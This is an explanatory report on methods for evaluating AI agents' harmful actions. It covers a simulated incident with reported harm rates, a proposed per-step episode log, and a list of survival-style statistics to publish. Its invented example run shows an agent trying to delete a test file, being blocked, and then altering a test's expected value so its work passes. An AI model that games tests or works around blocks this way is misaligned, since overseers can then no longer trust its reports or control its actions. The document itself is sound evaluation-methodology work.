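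Anthropic built a simulated version of one incident and ran several models in it to get comparable rates of harmful action. Claude Mythos 5, which had caused the original incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time. In this test, the company chose which runs to include before it knew how they would end. It remains cautious about the results because the models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The company would also have to report how and when the other 70% of runs ended to show whether the newer models were less inclined to do harm or just quit sooner.

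### A record for every step

Bouke proposes that evaluators log one row per step of each episode. The rows below apply his scheme to an invented run of the February task, in which the agent has ten tool calls and one test contradicts the specification.

| Step | What happened | Did a forbidden action take effect? | Did the agent try to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Wrote the program and found the contradiction | None attempted | No |
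| 5 | Tried to delete the test file | No, the software blocked it | No |
| 6 | Tried to report the problem and stop | None attempted | Yes, but the software ignored it |
| 7 | Changed the expected value in the test | Yes, so the episode ends in harm | No |

A results sheet would show only that this run ended in harm. The log also shows that the agent tried something forbidden two steps earlier and would have quit at step 6 if the exit had worked.

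Each row also identifies the model, the scenario and any group of related episodes. It records the budget, whether the agent has that information, whether the task is possible within the rules, and whether a monitor intervened. Events after the first harmful action, such as a late stop, go in a separate field. The last field points to the original transcript so others can check the coding.

The scheme is still largely untried. Bouke worked out how three public benchmarks would fit it and demonstrated it on one of them. He also tested the estimator on a short run with a small model, but only as a check that the calculation worked.

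He asks developers to include less in incident reports. They should state whether the agent could have completed the task within its limits, and whether it had a way to stop and tried to use it. They should also state what allowed the action to take effect, how many agents took part, and when the event happened, was discovered and became public. Only one of the 22 reports records whether the agent had a way to stop, and it does so because the stop command failed.

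Bouke's list for evaluations covers one study at a time. A comparison of two models also has to give them the same scenarios, budget and exit. Combining his list with the methods described earlier gives a short set of things to publish for each model:

1. The number of episodes started, and how many ended in harm, safe quitting, completion, a provider block, a crash or an exhausted budget. These should add up to the number started.
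2. The unit of a step, the budget, whether the agent knew it, and what happened when the agent tried to stop.
3. A table of the episodes at risk at each step, with the number that ended there in each way and the number cut off.
4. The cumulative incidence of harm and of quitting at the full budget and at an earlier step, with intervals that resample whole scenarios.
5. The harm and quitting hazards, with the number of blocked attempts and failed attempts to stop.

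For a budget of 50 steps, the third item is a table of 50 rows. A reader could use it to recalculate every hazard and cumulative incidence estimate in the fourth and fifth items, but would also need the results for each scenario to check the intervals.
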